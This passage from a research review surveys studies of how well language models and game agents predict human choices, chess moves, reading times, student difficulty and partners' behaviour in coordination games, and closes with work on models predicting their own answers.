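People's own choices correlated only 0.48 with expected value. According to error figures from Liu and colleagues, the majority choice was the option with the higher average payoff in about 74% of the problems, while GPT-4o, when it reasoned first, predicted that option in about 97%. Always predicting the higher average would therefore have been right about 74% of the time. GPT-4o departed from that rule in only about 3% of the problems, so it could have been right at most about 77% of the time. Compared with this baseline, its predictions showed very little knowledge of when people choose the option with the lower average payoff.

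The more capable models still predicted people better than the least capable one did. Llama 3 8B's predictions were less rational and less accurate than GPT-4-Turbo's. Some of its errors came from misunderstanding the gambles, which kept it from predicting the choices of people who could compare them. More capable models avoided those errors and could work out the best choice, but they mostly predicted that people would make it.

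Liu and colleagues tested four models both with and without reasoning before the answer. Reasoning improved the correlation with people's real choices for all four models, but it also increased the average squared error for three of them. With a chain of thought, the models gave the same answer every time, in effect predicting that everyone would choose alike. If 60% of people choose the first gamble, predicting that everyone will choose it gets the majority right but is off by 40 percentage points. Answers given without reasoning varied more, but GPT-4-Turbo's sometimes seemed not to depend on the probabilities at all.

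Noise in people's choices doesn't explain these results. The psychologists who collected the gambles had shown that fairly simple machine-learning models could predict the choices, and Binz and a colleague later did about as well by fine-tuning a language model on the same data. General models had not learned to do this from ordinary text. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because editors remove many mistakes and fallacies from books and articles before anyone trains on them. GPT-4o may also have been able to predict human error more realistically than it did. When Liu and colleagues asked it what monkeys would choose, its answers were less rational than its predictions for people, and closer to what people had chosen.

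People make the same mistake about one another, and Liu and colleagues found that models do too. In a second task, the model was shown which of several sets of objects a person had chosen and had to infer what the person liked. Models that infer preferences from choices, called inverse models, usually assume that people choose more or less rationally. Across the 47 choices in the task, GPT-4o's inferences, made with a chain of thought, correlated 0.97 with those of human observers. The models had apparently learned how people think others choose, rather than how people actually choose. Human judges would find such a model's interpretations sensible because they would have made the same ones, so they would not notice the error in a system that learns what people value from their choices.

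Tests of newer models suggest that reasoning still makes their predictions worse. Asano and colleagues found that when Qwen3-8B reasoned first, its loss rose from 1.03 to 1.52 on choices involving risk or delay and from 0.93 to 1.68 on bandit tasks. The 14-billion-parameter version got worse in the same way. Some of this may be overconfidence, because a confident mistake raises the loss much more than a hesitant one. Neither Asano's team nor Ziems's measured whether newer models still expect people to pick the option with the higher average payoff, so it is uncertain how much current models overestimate people's rationality.

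### Chess

Chess makes it unusually easy to separate a program's playing ability from its knowledge of how people play. Programs have been much stronger than any human for about twenty years, and websites have recorded more than a billion games between people of every level. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) had programs predict the next move in online games at nine human skill levels, with about 500,000 positions at each level. They left out each player's first five moves because many players memorise those.

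Stockfish, the computer world champion at the time, matched between 33% and 41% of human moves. It plays by searching through possible moves and replies. Chess sites weaken it for human opponents by limiting how far ahead it looks, but this doesn't make it play more like a human. The version that looked 15 moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, was the best at predicting human moves, even those of weak players. But a version that looked one move ahead did better than one that looked five ahead. Every version predicted strong players better than weak ones.

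People often play good moves, which is probably why a program that finds good moves often predicts theirs correctly. It doesn't specifically model what people do when they miss the best move. The strongest versions of Stockfish differed considerably in playing strength but hardly at all in how well they predicted people, so beyond a certain strength, playing better seems to add little predictive accuracy.

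Leela, an open version of DeepMind's AlphaZero, learned chess by playing against itself. An early, weak version matched human players' moves about 26% of the time, and the strongest one tested matched them 46% of the time. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg then trained the same kind of neural network on 12 million human games at each skill level, to predict the player's move instead of finding the best one. The resulting programs, called Maia, matched up to 52.9% of moves. Each did best on players at or near the level it had trained on, and they were also better than Leela at predicting serious mistakes.

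Maia predicts the move that looks most natural for a player of a given level, without calculating what would follow. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg let it search ahead, its accuracy dropped by 5 to 10 points. The drop was about as large as Maia's lead over the best version of Leela, so training on human games was not enough on its own to produce that lead. Searching shifted Maia's predictions towards stronger moves, much as a chain of thought shifted GPT-4o's predictions towards the option with the higher average payoff.

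*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the separate programs with a single one that takes both players' ratings into account. It correctly predicted 53.3% of people's moves, compared with 51.4% for the best original Maia, 44.5% for the best Leela and 40.4% for the best Stockfish. In this test, the strongest of three Leela versions predicted people's moves no better than the weakest. Nobody knows how much more accurate these predictions can get, because two players of equal strength often choose different moves in the same position.

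Maia-2 improved more in the consistency of its predictions across skill levels. As players get better, they should be steadily more likely to find the right move in a given position. The original Maia programs' predictions followed this pattern in only 1% of a sample of positions, because each program had learned its level separately and one might predict a blunder where those for neighbouring levels did not. Maia-2's predictions followed it in 27%. A model that predicts half of people's moves can therefore still give an unrealistic picture of how they learn.

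Knowledge of how people are taught may also help. Skidanov, Weiss and colleagues (2025), in *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess*, hand-coded textbook advice such as "control the centre" and "castle early" into a program. They report that simple machine learning using this advice outperformed Maia by 25%. They tested only openings, where textbook advice is most specific and Maia's creators had skipped the first moves, so the method may do less well later in the game.

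### Reading times

In two other areas, researchers have reported that greater capability makes predictions worse. One is the speed at which people read. Readers slow down at words they did not expect, and psychologists estimate how unexpected a word is by its surprisal:

surprisal = −log P(word | the words before it)

The probability comes from a language model. With base-2 logarithms, a word with a probability of 50% has a surprisal of 1, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10. If the model's probabilities roughly match a reader's expectations, words with high surprisal should take longer to read.

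Early studies found that better language models predicted reading times better. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the opposite. They tested 17 models from three families, with 124 million to 66 billion parameters, on reading times from 181 people reading stories and 10 people reading newspaper editorials. They measured how much each model's surprisal improved a prediction of reading times based on simpler facts such as word length. The smallest model in each family improved the prediction most, and each larger one improved it less.

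The larger models mispredicted reading times mainly for nouns and adjectives, especially names, which people read more slowly than the models' surprisal predicted. A large model may have been trained on enough text about a minor politician to predict the surname from the first name, but most readers slow down because they have never heard of the politician.

Larger models usually train on more text, so Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, separated the effects of size and training data. They tested saved versions of eight models of different sizes that had trained on the same text in the same order. Most of the models predicted reading times best after about two billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at that point size made no systematic difference. By the end of training, at about 300 billion tokens, larger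 models did worse. Very small models also did badly, so a model needs some capacity to form humanlike expectations. But most of the decline came from the quantity of text, which larger models were better able to absorb.

Later work has mostly supported the finding. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal Is Not Due to Data Leakage* (2025) rules out one explanation, that the models had already seen the test passages in training. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) finds the same trend in brain scans. The best predictors may be models that behave like n-grams, which guess each word from only the last few, as *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) argues. That paper also reports that simple word frequencies improve the predictions more as the language model gets better.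 Most of the evidence is from English, and *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) raises the possibility that the trend depends on the kind of text.

These studies all used the model's own expectations in place of the reader's, rather than asking the model how long a person would take to read a word. This is a form of simulation, and it fails when the model has far more knowledge than the reader. The failure resembles the curse of knowledge, except that the method gives the model no way to correct for its extra knowledge. A large model might still predict reading times well if it could use a general fact about people, such as that unfamiliar names slow them down.

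### What students find hard

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, directly asked 21 models to estimate how difficult students would find more than 4,000 questions from a medical licensing exam, an English reading test and the SAT, the American college admission test. The models had the correct answers when making their estimates. The researchers then compared the models' difficulty rankings with how real students had done.

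GPT-4.1 had the highest average correlation, 0.44, while the newer GPT-5 reached only 0.34. The weakest models scored lower still, with 0.24 for GPT-3.5 and 0.04 for Llama 2 7B, so greater capability did not consistently make predictions worse. GPT-5 ranked first of the 21 models on the medical exam but third from last on SAT mathematics. The advanced models tended to underestimate how hard the questions were, and models agreed with one another more than with the students' results.

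One cause is that the questions are no longer hard for the models. Of the medical questions that students found hardest, 70% were answered correctly by more than nine in ten models. Role play did not help much. When Li, Chen and colleagues told models to answer as weak students, the models' accuracy usually changed by less than one percentage point. GPT-5 got about 94% of the medical questions right whether or not it was playing a weak student. Averaging its difficulty estimates over several imagined types of student raised its correlation to 0.47, but the researchers think the averaging mostly cancelled out random variation.

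Two studies from 2026 had better results. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.44 for Claude Opus 5 on 201 of the same medical questions, and 0.49 on an exam for physician assistants. GPT-5 had reached 0.36 on the full set of medical questions. With so few questions, the difference between 0.36 and 0.44 could be chance, but the results don't suggest that newer models are getting worse at predicting difficulty.

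Xiong and colleagues also found that models judge difficulty better by comparing questions than by rating them one at a time. When Gemma 4, an open model from Google, repeatedly chose which of two medical questions was harder, the ranking built from its choices correlated 0.42 with the actual difficulty ranking, compared with 0.35 for its ratings. A model can judge which of two questions would give students more trouble without estimating how good the students are in general, which a rating requires.

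In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) used role play to predict how hard students find school mathematics questions. They had models answer 631 questions as a class of imaginary students, from weak to advanced, and counted how many of these students got each question right. For the best models, these counts correlated 0.75 to 0.82 with the results of real American students, depending on the school year. Asking the models directly what percentage of students would succeed worked poorly.

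How well a model simulates students seems to depend on more than its mathematical ability. Acquaye and colleagues conclude that models weaker at mathematics simulate students better, because the Gemma models outperformed Llama and Qwen models that solved more of the problems. But in their data, Llama 3 8B solved 81% of the questions, about as many as the two larger Gemma 3 models (78% and 83%), yet on eighth-grade questions its simulated classes correlated only 0.44 with real ones, compared with 0.70 and 0.72 for Gemma. Models that make mistakes equally often can therefore differ in whether they make them on the same questions as students. A model that never made mistakes would have to know which ones students make and imitate them deliberately.

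### Post-training and prompting

Most models that people use have gone through post-training, in which developers train a text predictor further to be a helpful assistant. An assistant should usually give the best answer it can, whereas a population gives many different answers, some of them bad. Ziems and colleagues excluded post-trained models from their study, citing evidence that post-training makes a model's simulated opinions and choices less varied than people's. Their finding that scale helps may therefore not apply to assistants. Liu and colleagues did not test the same models before and after post-training, so it is hard to tell how much post-training contributed to the rationality error they found.

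Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, had 12 models of this kind play the participants in 15 earlier studies of online security and privacy. Each model averaged between 50 and 64 on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-4.1 scored lowest, at 50, while the smaller GPT-4.1-Mini scored 61. GPT-5 did no better when it reasoned for longer.

The scoring makes some of these differences hard to interpret. The behaviour tests score how strongly the simulated people reacted to a change in their situation, without comparing this to how strongly real people reacted. A simulation in which the change made no difference gets 50 points. One in which it made people 40% more likely to reveal personal information gets about 54, and full marks require a hundredfold effect. A model that exaggerated the effect would therefore score higher than one that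 got its size right. The attitude tests do compare simulated answers with real ones, and GPT-4.1-Nano, the smallest model in its family, scored highest on them.

Prompting changed the results about as much as the choice of model did on some tests, and not always in the same direction. Telling models to weigh effort, convenience and risk as people do in everyday life raised the average score by two to three points. The description of the simulated person mattered more. One survey question was whether people shred personal documents. When the description covered someone's general attitude to privacy, the models' answers varied, and 125 of 759 simulated people mentioned practical matters such as not owning a shredder. With a description written for the survey's specific topic, 754 of the 759 gave the most careful answer possible.

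The same kind of specific description improved the results in the tests of behaviour. In one test, real people had revealed more about themselves when a website displayed a link to its privacy policy. With general descriptions, nearly all the simulated people gave false information whether or not the link was there. With specific descriptions, all 100 simulated people gave false information without the link, and only 21 did with it. A researcher who already has the human results can pick whichever description reproduces them, but someone using a model to predict behaviour that nobody has measured would not know which to choose.

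## Games and joint tasks with human and AI partners

A system that mispredicts a survey answer loses only a little accuracy, but in a game it has to act on its predictions, and its mistakes hurt its results. Games can therefore show whether a system uses what it knows about another player. They also measure other skills, though, because a player can win by being faster or too unpredictable to exploit.

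How much a wrong model of a human hurts an AI agent depends on whether the two are competing or cooperating. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compares two simple games. In the competitive game, the agent assumes that its human opponent will play perfectly and picks the move that guarantees it 3 points. If the human blunders, the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, the agent assumes the same of its human partner and picks the move that could earn them 8 points. If the human does something else, they get 1, the worst possible result. An agent that expects perfect play can therefore beat people at Go and still be a poor partner.

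### Agents that expect a copy of themselves

Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it for 20 points. The study used five kitchens, including some where the cooks easily get in each other's way and others where they have to divide up the work.

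The researchers trained three kinds of agent. One trained with copies of itself (self-play), and another with a varied population of AI agents. The third trained with an imitation human, a small neural network that had learned to copy people's moves from about a dozen recorded games in each kitchen. The first two kinds scored very well with partners like themselves but far worse with a second imitation human that none of the agents had played with before. They struggled even to match a program that simply copied people.

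Sixty people then each played in all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the imitation human scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. Overall, it scored significantly higher than both the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained one (p < 0.01). In some kitchens it also outscored pairs of people.

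The self-play agents failed because they projected their own behavior onto their partners. In a kitchen with two pots, they had learned to use only the top one. People used both, so an agent would wait for its partner to deliver soup from the top pot while the partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents expected everyone to walk round in the same direction, and they kept bumping into people until the people gave way. Carroll and colleagues also measured how well each kind of agent would have predicted people's moves. The agents trained without human data predicted them poorly, and the imitation humans did much better.

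A planning program, which worked out the best joint plan for both cooks and revised it after every step, made a different mistake. It did badly with the imitation human, apparently because it planned for a perfectly efficient partner, and the imitation human moved much more slowly. The program did well when it had an exact model of that partner, but with an imperfect model based on different recordings of people, the pair got stuck repeating the same moves. A planner that treats a slightly wrong model of its partner as exact can do worse than one with no human model.

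The differences between agents were smaller with real people than with imitation humans. Carroll and colleagues think this is because people learned the agents' habits and worked around them, for instance by keeping out of a corner that an agent always walked through. A team's score therefore depends partly on how well the human models the agent, and an adaptable human can hide faults in the agent's model of them.

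### Learning to work with strangers

Recordings of people helped, but the imitation humans were poor in two of the kitchens, and the agent trained with them had little advantage there. Unlike real people, the imitation humans also never learned from experience during a game. Researchers have since tried to prepare agents for human partners without using human data.

One approach is to stop agents from developing private codes. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players can't see their own cards and rely on hints from their partners. Carroll and colleagues cite agents that learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, which no human would immediately understand. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) describes how Hanabi agents that score well together fail with partners trained separately.

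Agents that trained together can do badly with a stranger, as a simple game shows. Two players must each pull one of ten levers without talking. If they pull the same lever, each gets $1, or 90 cents if it is one particular lever. If they pull different levers, they get nothing. Two agents that trained together might settle on the third lever and get $1 every time. But to a stranger, the third lever looks the same as the eight other $1 levers. If the stranger picks one of those nine at random, the agent will earn 11 cents on average. Two strangers who both reason that only the 90-cent lever stands out will pull it and get 90 cents each.

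*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) turns this reasoning into a training method and tests it on a lever game and on Hanabi. During training, the method swaps the labels of interchangeable things, such as the colours in Hanabi, so the two partners can't rely on a code that gives "red" a special meaning. They have to find strategies that would make sense to a stranger. The method removes arbitrary habits but can't teach agents human ones. If people tend to play their oldest card first, for example, an agent would still need to learn that from people.

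Carroll and colleagues had also suggested that an agent trained only with copies of itself might learn more general ways of cooperating if it had to work in any kitchen. In 2025, Kunal Jha and colleagues found that self-play across many computer-generated kitchens did improve coordination with new human partners. A habit such as always walking clockwise probably doesn't last when the kitchen keeps changing.

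Training in varied surroundings does not always prepare agents for unfamiliar partners. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, tested agents on a task in which two players must meet at one of two goals. Agents trained with copies of themselves in varied surroundings coped well with new goal positions but did worse with unfamiliar partners. When both the goal positions and the partners were new, these agents scored about half as much as agents that had also trained with varied partners.

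The varied partners were six AI agents, each saved at early, middle and late stages of training, so that some were clumsy and others skilled. Zhang and colleagues also trained their agent to predict what the kitchen would look like a moment later. Doing this well required anticipating its partner. In a test with 73 people in two *Overcooked* kitchens, the agent scored higher than five earlier kinds of agent, and people rated it the most adaptable. It had never trained in those kitchens, although four of the five earlier kinds had.

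The agent had also learned to distinguish its partners by skill. A simple classifier could identify an AI partner's stage of training from the agent's internal activity, and it became more accurate as the game went on. In one situation, the agent put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was skilled, but with a less skilled partner it put the onion where it would complete at least one soup. This is a simple case of locating someone in Mind-space, with skill as the only dimension. Zhang and colleagues found that the agent tracked a partner's general skill rather than that partner's intentions. It predicted people's movements better than chance and was most accurate for those who played well, just as Stockfish was most accurate for strong chess players.

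AI agents still coordinate less well with people than with other AI agents. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), 40 people played *Overcooked* with agents trained by several methods, and scores were generally lower than when AI agents played with one another. The paper attributes this to differences in how much experience people had with the game.

### Choosing the same word

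Language models learn mostly from human writing rather than from playing with copies of themselves, but they make a similar mistake. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the Epistemic Asymmetry Schelling Task. A Schelling point is a choice that people can settle on without communicating because it stands out to all of them.

In one example, one player has the role of a tailor and the other that of a surgeon. Both see the words "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches" and win only if they choose the same one. The best choice depends on what each knows about the other:

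- If both know each other's profession, they should choose "stitches", which fits both.
- If the tailor knows about the surgeon but the surgeon knows nothing about the tailor, they should choose "scalpel". The surgeon has only their own profession to go on, and the tailor should realise this.
- If neither knows the other's profession, they should choose "bicycle", which has nothing to do with either.

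The players always knew who knew what. Each model played 90 games with a copy of itself, one for each combination of ten pairs of professions, three states of knowledge and three wordings of the instructions, for a total of 1,260 games across all models.

Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word in nearly every game when both players or just one knew the other's profession. When neither knew, it struggled unless it was instructed to think about what the other player knew. Most other models chose the expected word in fewer than half of the games when both players knew, and in about 20–30% when one did. When neither knew, most succeeded in 10–30% of games with the more helpful instructions and almost always failed without them. Two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word in 1 in 16 games (about 6%), so the weaker models often did better than chance, but not by much.

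When only one player knew the other's profession, that player usually caused the failure. A tailor who knew the other player was a surgeon would choose "fabric" or "stitches", as if the surgeon also knew they were playing with a tailor. The models' written reasoning often treated private knowledge as shared, much as GPT-4o expected a neighbour to avoid a snake that only the reader knew about. When neither player knew the other's profession, the most common error was to choose the word for one's own profession. Some models correctly described what each player knew but still chose the wrong word.

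The expected answer is debatable when neither player knows the other's profession. A tailor who sees "scalpel" and "stitches" on the list might guess that the partner is a surgeon, which would make "stitches" a sensible choice. Such guesses probably explain only a few failures, since most came from players choosing their own word. Still, they make the low scores harder to interpret without human results for comparison. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios and classified the errors in the models' reasoning, which may have favoured it.

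Playing with a copy also makes the task easier, because simulating a partner with the same decision process should work almost perfectly. The weaker models still failed. They had the right decision process but gave it the wrong information about what the partner knew. Rocca and colleagues plan to pair different models with each other and with people, which would test whether a model can also allow for a partner that thinks differently.

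### Guessing two-thirds of the average

For about thirty years, economists have used a game in which it matters most how far the other players will reason. Every player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others choose at random, the average will be about 50, so the best guess is 33. If they have all worked this out and guess 33, the best guess is 22, and if they expect that and guess 22, it is 15. Repeating this reasoning leads to 0, the only guess that makes sense if all the players reason perfectly and know that everyone else does.

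Against real people, 0 is a poor guess. Most people stop after one or two steps of reasoning and guess around 33 or 22. To win, a player has to predict how many steps the others will take and then take one more.

In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) had 28 models guess 50 times against each of three kinds of opponent: humans, other AI models, and AI models "like you". Twenty-one of the models guessed clearly lower when they expected AI opponents. Their median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against both kinds of AI. The other seven were mostly older or smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which usually guessed 50 against any opponent.

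A model can tell opponents apart and still predict them wrongly. The models never played one another, but their guesses show what would have won. When the opponents were "other AI models", the 28 models' guesses averaged about 8.6, counting each model equally, so the best guess would have been just under 6. If each model had entered its average guess, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have won with 5.25, and GPT-4, from 2023, would have come second with 5.12. GPT-5 would have been far behind with 0.42. Even if only the 21 models that told opponents apart had played, the best guess would have been a little over 3.

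The 12 models with a median guess of 0 against both kinds of AI were therefore right about copies of themselves but wrong about AI models in general. They expected other models to reason as far as they did, which looks like projection. But the instructions didn't list their opponents, so the 12 models had no way to tell that these would include GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The models may have predicted people better than they predicted one another. Kim did not recruit any people, but if human guesses average between 22 and 33, the best guess against them is between 15 and 22, and the models' median guess was 20. This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that models expect people to choose more rationally than they do. But many books and articles describe the game and its usual results, so the models may have learned from them how people play it. People may predict models less accurately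 than models predict people. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), people played this game against two chatbots from 2023, and both chatbots guessed 50.

Kim interprets the results as evidence of self-awareness, defined as adjusting one's strategy to the type of opponent, and concludes that the models consider themselves more rational than other AI systems and people. The results don't support such a strong reading. A model could lower its guess against AI because its training text describes computers as logical, without knowing anything about itself. Adding the phrase "like you" lowered the typical guess by only about one more point on average, and it didn't change the median for 13 of the 21 models.

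Even a lower guess against similar models would not show that a model thinks highly of itself. Guessing 0 makes sense only if the others can be relied on to reason the same way, and a copy is the opponent most likely to. A mediocre player who knew everyone else was a copy would also have reason to guess lower than against strangers.

### Learning from an opponent's moves

Kim's models had to predict opponents they had never seen play, whereas a player in a repeated game can learn from what the opponent does. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared 251 people with 2,099 language-model agents in two repeated games. Each agent was a separate run of one of four models, so the large number of games did not involve a large variety of players.

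In the inspection game, the player is an employee who decides in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employee gets a higher payoff by working when the employer inspects and by shirking when it doesn't. The employer was an algorithm that learned from how often the employee worked and accounted for what the employee had probably come to expect of it. The table gives the average payoff per round, first when the researchers asked only for a choice and then when they also asked for a prediction of the employer's move beforehand.

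| Player | Choice only | Prediction first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | – |
| People | about 27 | – |

GPT-5 already reasons before it answers, so Sohail and colleagues did not ask it for a prediction first. It did about as well as people, as did GPT-4.1 when it predicted first. All the others did significantly worse.

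Asking for a prediction greatly improved the payoffs, mainly because it led models to vary their behaviour. When asked only for a choice, DeepSeek had worked in 1% of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 5%, which made them very easy for the employer to catch. GPT-4.1's predictions were right more often than chance, DeepSeek's were no better than chance, and Gemini's were worse. DeepSeek still earned 25.1, so a player can earn roughly that much by guessing. About 6.5 points of GPT-4.1's 9.3-point gain brought it up to that level, and only the remaining 2.8 came from predicting the employer.

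People's payoff of about 27 was also only slightly above that level. The employer was hard for anyone to predict, so equal payoffs in this game don't show that GPT-5 and people are equally good at modelling an opponent.

Rock-paper-scissors showed clearer differences between GPT-5, DeepSeek and people. They played 40 rounds against each of three algorithms that reasoned at different depths. The simplest followed the pattern of its own past moves, the second tried to outguess a player who followed such a pattern, and the third tried to outguess a player who reasoned like the second. GPT-5 outscored people and DeepSeek against all three. Its score also rose by about 0.06 points per round with each step up in the opponent's depth, while people's fell by 0.03 and DeepSeek's by 0.23. Asking DeepSeek to predict its opponent's move first halved its decline but left its overall score about the same,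 so it must have done worse against the simplest opponent.

Sohail and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how many steps ahead each player was reasoning. The right number is one more than the opponent's. GPT-5 usually achieved this however many steps its opponent reasoned, while people did so reliably only against the simplest algorithm.

The comparison was not quite equal, because GPT-5 could see a written record of the last ten rounds and had no time limit, while people had to rely on memory and choose within three seconds. The algorithms also suited the researchers' measure of reasoning because each kept to one fixed depth, whereas a person may reason two steps ahead in one round and choose on a whim in the next. GPT-5 accurately modelled opponents built very differently from itself, but they were far simpler than a person. They were also too simple to run a copy of GPT-5,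 so the proof that mutual prediction can fail did not apply.

However, *Not Yet* (2026) reports that people outperformed language models in a tournament of Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide a limited number of troops among several battlefields. No division is best against every opponent, so players have to anticipate how the other entrants will divide their troops.

### Programs that describe people and models

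Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, tried to find differences in strategy that win rates don't show. They used 129,087 rock-paper-scissors choices that 411 people had made against 15 algorithms in 300-round games, and had four language models play the same algorithms under similar conditions.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people did against the algorithms that followed fixed patterns. They found the patterns sooner, but people eventually reached similar win rates. A smaller model, GPT OSS 120B, won less often as the game went on, perhaps because it couldn't make use of such a long record. In a similar but shorter game in 2024, GPT-3.5 played no better than chance and GPT-4 played worse than people, so capable models have become much better at exploiting this kind of opponent.

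Wang and colleagues then searched for a short computer program to predict the next move of each kind of player. They used AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to rewrite programs repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best, in this case for accuracy and simplicity. They chose the simplest program that predicted nearly as well as the best one.

The researchers also tested each program on the other players. The program for people predicted every language model worse than that model's own program did, and the programs for language models predicted people worse than the program for people did. The researchers had adjusted each program's numerical settings to fit the new player before testing it, so the poorer predictions came from the way the programs worked. Without that adjustment, the predictions would presumably have been even worse. The programs for the two Gemini models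 and GPT-5.1 were almost interchangeable, although two different companies had built those models.

The programs differ most in how they keep track of the opponent. The one for people counts how often the opponent has played each move. The ones for the Gemini models count how often each move has followed each other move, and the one for GPT-5.1 keeps an even more detailed record. Suppose an opponent plays rock, paper and scissors repeatedly in that order. Each move comes up a third of the time, so simple counts don't help predict the next one, but a record of which move follows which predicts it every time. The program for people could still learn to beat this opponent without predicting it well, because it also tracks which of its own moves have worked after each combination of moves.

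None of these programs considers what the opponent thinks about the player. This is hard to reconcile with Sohail and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-5 reasoned several steps deep, although they tested a slightly older model against different algorithms. Wang's strongest models also did worse against algorithms that adapted to them than against those that didn't. Both studies inferred strategies from choices alone, so Povinelli and Vonk's objection about chimpanzees applies here too. The players may be tracking only moves, not thoughts. Wang and colleagues present their programs as hypotheses about how the players choose, not as descriptions of the players' internal workings.

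The programs are also the researchers' models of the players, not the players' models of one another, so the test doesn't show that GPT-5.1 would predict people badly. It does suggest that GPT-5.1 would make systematic errors if it assumed that people play as it does, and that people would make errors if they assumed that GPT-5.1 plays as they do. Those errors might be smaller for some people than for others, because the program for people describes the average of 411 players, and Wang and colleagues think that experts probably track their opponents in more detail than the average player.

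## How well AI systems predict themselves and each other

If resembling the target helps a modeller, an AI system should be best at predicting itself. In the two-thirds game, a dozen models were right about copies of themselves and wrong about AI models in general, but a model that always guesses 0 would be right about its copies without any self-knowledge. A stricter test is whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than an outsider with the same evidence. Philosophers call this advantage privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can notice in themselves without observing their behaviour.

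### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked four models about answers the models had not yet given. For example, they asked a model what the second letter of its completion would be if it were given the phrase "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would have written "Fuji", the correct answer was "u". The model had to reply without a chain of thought. The researchers asked about a property of the completion because a model asked for the completion itself could ignore the hypothetical wording and simply complete the phrase.

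Untrained models did about as well as a baseline that always gives the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of prompts. They also fine-tuned a second model on the same examples, which gave it the same evidence about the first model but no way to look inside it.

Llama 70B predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted them correctly 31.8% of the time after training on Llama's behaviour. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time and Llama predicted it correctly 36.6% of the time. General ability can't explain these results, because each model predicted itself better than the other model did. Extra data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. GPT-3.5, the weakest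 model, had a self-prediction advantage of less than one percentage point.

In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without telling it anything about the change. Where its answers had changed, it predicted the new ones 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7%. This is hard to explain if it had only memorised facts about itself. Binder and colleagues suggest that the models first worked out internally what they would write and then picked out the second letter. Those would be ideal conditions for simulation, because each model would be simulating itself.

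The advantage was limited to short answers. Models could not beat the baseline when predicting the length of their response or the main character's name in a story they would write, perhaps because they could not simulate so much text in a single step. They also had no advantage in predicting something of more practical importance, whether they would abandon an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

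### Later tests of introspection

Researchers have since found privileged access in some tasks and not in others. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether a model's explanation of its own behaviour helps other models predict what it will do. These self-explanations helped more than explanations from outside models, even stronger ones. Some of the advantage may come from models seeing their own written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason before answering, also showed an advantage. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also argues that models have real self-knowledge, based on tests of their arbitrary preferences, which logic alone would not reveal.

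Some other apparent self-knowledge turned out to be equally available to other models. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a finding that a model's judgements of whether sentences are grammatical matched its own probabilities for those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities. A model can sometimes identify how random its developers have set its output to be, but *In-Context Neurofeedback* points out that a different model can do this equally well from the same text. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeats Binder's comparison using Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, training each to predict its own behaviour and the other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

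Even when a model predicts itself better than others can, it may not be observing its own thinking. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models to have random preferences, then asked them how much weight they put on different considerations. After further training on examples of accurate reports, the models' answers correlated about 0.75 with the true weights. Models without the training could not guess the weights. But the fine-tuning may also have stored a fact about the preferences, which the model could then recall as people can recall their blood type without sensing it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes from the earlier experiments that LLMs model themselves better than others can, but that this does not show explicit awareness of their own processing.

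### Describing one's own conduct

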